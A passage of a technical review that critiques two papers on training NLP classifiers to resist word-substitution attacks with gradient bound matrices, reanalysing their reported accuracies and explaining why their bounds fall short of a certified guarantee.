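Two recent papers build the input gradient into the defence instead. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix M for a network layer F. Each entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the derivative of output i with respect to input j, in absolute value, at every permitted input. By the mean value theorem, changing the input by δ then changes output i by at most

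Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

Training adds the sum of all the entries of M to the loss, so the network learns to respond less to any change in its input. Bouri and Saoud derive M for the LSTM, Kim's convolutional network and S4, which processes text in sequence with linear updates. An epoch of training a bidirectional LSTM took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval bound propagation, an older method that tracks the range of values each unit could take.

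*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) extends the method for the LSTM and the convolutional network. It also penalises a tensor T, whose entries limit the second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. This is a sensible target because a changing gradient makes the linear estimate choose "decent" over "fine".

Both papers test these two kinds of classifier with PWWS, a genetic search and particle swarm optimisation, on 1,000 texts per dataset. The 2025 paper also attacks S4 and BERT with TextFooler. Neither paper runs a gradient attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on ordinary texts and then under whichever of the three attacks did the most damage:

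| Dataset and classifier | Normal training | Matrix (2025) | Matrix and tensor (2026), as printed | 2026, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 89.7, 0.6 | 90.2, 76.3 | 79.4, 80.3 | 63.8 |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 89.1, 0.2 | 89.6, 76.8 | 88.4, 85.6 | 75.7 |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 72.6, 4.9 | 72.8, 66.1 | 63.3, 88.6 | 56.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers, bidirectional LSTM | 74.7, 6.5 | 73.0, 67.0 | 66.4, 87.5 | 58.1 |

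The 2026 convolutional network appears more accurate under attack than on ordinary texts, which is impossible if both figures cover the same texts. This happens because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the classifier had already labelled correctly. Bouri and Saoud mention no such filter. Multiplying the 2026 figures by the accuracy on ordinary texts gives the last column, which is lower than the 2025 result in every row. If the 2025 figures cover all texts, the tensor made the classifiers less accurate under attack, and the reported gain of up to 23.4 points comes from the change in measurement.

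The 2025 results are better founded, but they also rest partly on numbers taken from earlier work. The IMDB row for training with FGPM repeats figures that Yang, Wang and He published in 2022. Under PWWS, training with the matrix beat the best earlier defence by only 0.4 points on the convolutional network and 2.6 on the LSTM. The largest gain on IMDB, 8.8 points, came under particle swarm optimisation. Each earlier defence scored about the same under all three attacks, whereas the matrix-trained networks scored about eight points higher under particle swarm optimisation than under the other two. A difference in how the two groups set up that attack could produce this pattern.

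### What a certified bound would cover

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the accuracy that would survive the best possible attack. A certificate gives a lower limit, because if the correct class leads by more than any permitted swaps could take away, no search over those swaps can change the label, whether it uses gradients, queries or random choice.

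The invented example shows how this works and what it costs. Take the smallest rectangle that contains "good", "fine" and "decent". Within it, the derivative of the score is at most 1.1 in the first coordinate and 2.0 in the second, so M = (1.1, 2.0). The second derivatives give a tensor term of 3|δ₁δ₂|. The bounds on the change in score are then:

| Swap for "good" | True change | Matrix bound (2025) | Matrix and tensor bound (2026) | Gradient at "good" plus tensor term |
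|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | −0.24 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| decent | +0.12 | 1.26 | 1.80 | 0.96 |

If "positive" leads by 1.5, the matrix certifies that neither synonym can flip the label. If it leads by 1, the matrix certifies this for "fine" but not for "decent", even though "decent" would not flip the label either.

The 2026 bound is always at least as loose as the 2025 one for the same matrix, because it adds a term that can't be negative to a sum that was already sufficient. Bouri and colleagues nevertheless describe their guarantees as tighter. The last column shows how a curvature term could help: combine it with the actual gradient at the original text instead of the worst gradient anywhere. Their proof passes through that expression and then replaces the gradient with M. (The expression would need a smooth network, and max pooling has kinks where the winning window changes.)

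Neither paper turns its bound into a certified accuracy. The "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% in the 2025 paper is the bidirectional LSTM's accuracy under particle swarm optimisation, and the 90.7% in the 2026 paper is the convolutional network's under the same attack. Several steps are missing between the matrix and a certificate for a whole text:

- For the LSTM, the programs compute the matrix only for the last cell in each direction. A certificate would have to follow a changed word through every later cell.
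- The layer F ends before the logits, so the bound leaves out the final layer. A network could make its features ten times smaller and its final weights ten times larger, which would shrink M without changing a single prediction.
- For the convolutional network, the bound adds up the effects of changes to every word, although each filter's output depends on one window. With 200 words and windows of three, that makes it roughly 67 times too loose if every word changes by a similar amount.

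A certificate also holds only for the listed words. Both papers define the permitted synonyms as up to eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in GloVe, but describe PWWS as using WordNet and particle swarm optimisation as using HowNet. Words from those sources may be outside the list, in which case the bound would not cover them.

Without a certificate, the choice of attacks matters more. Bouri and Saoud argue that a less sensitive network should also resist gradient-based attacks, which is plausible but untested. FGPM was weaker than a genetic search on ordinary classifiers, so adding it alone would probably tell us little. An attack like that of Lei and colleagues would be a more informative test, because it uses the gradient to pick several positions and then runs the classifier on combinations of replacements. PWWS fixes its replacements one word at a time and can miss such combinations,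 while the two population searches find them only if they sample them.
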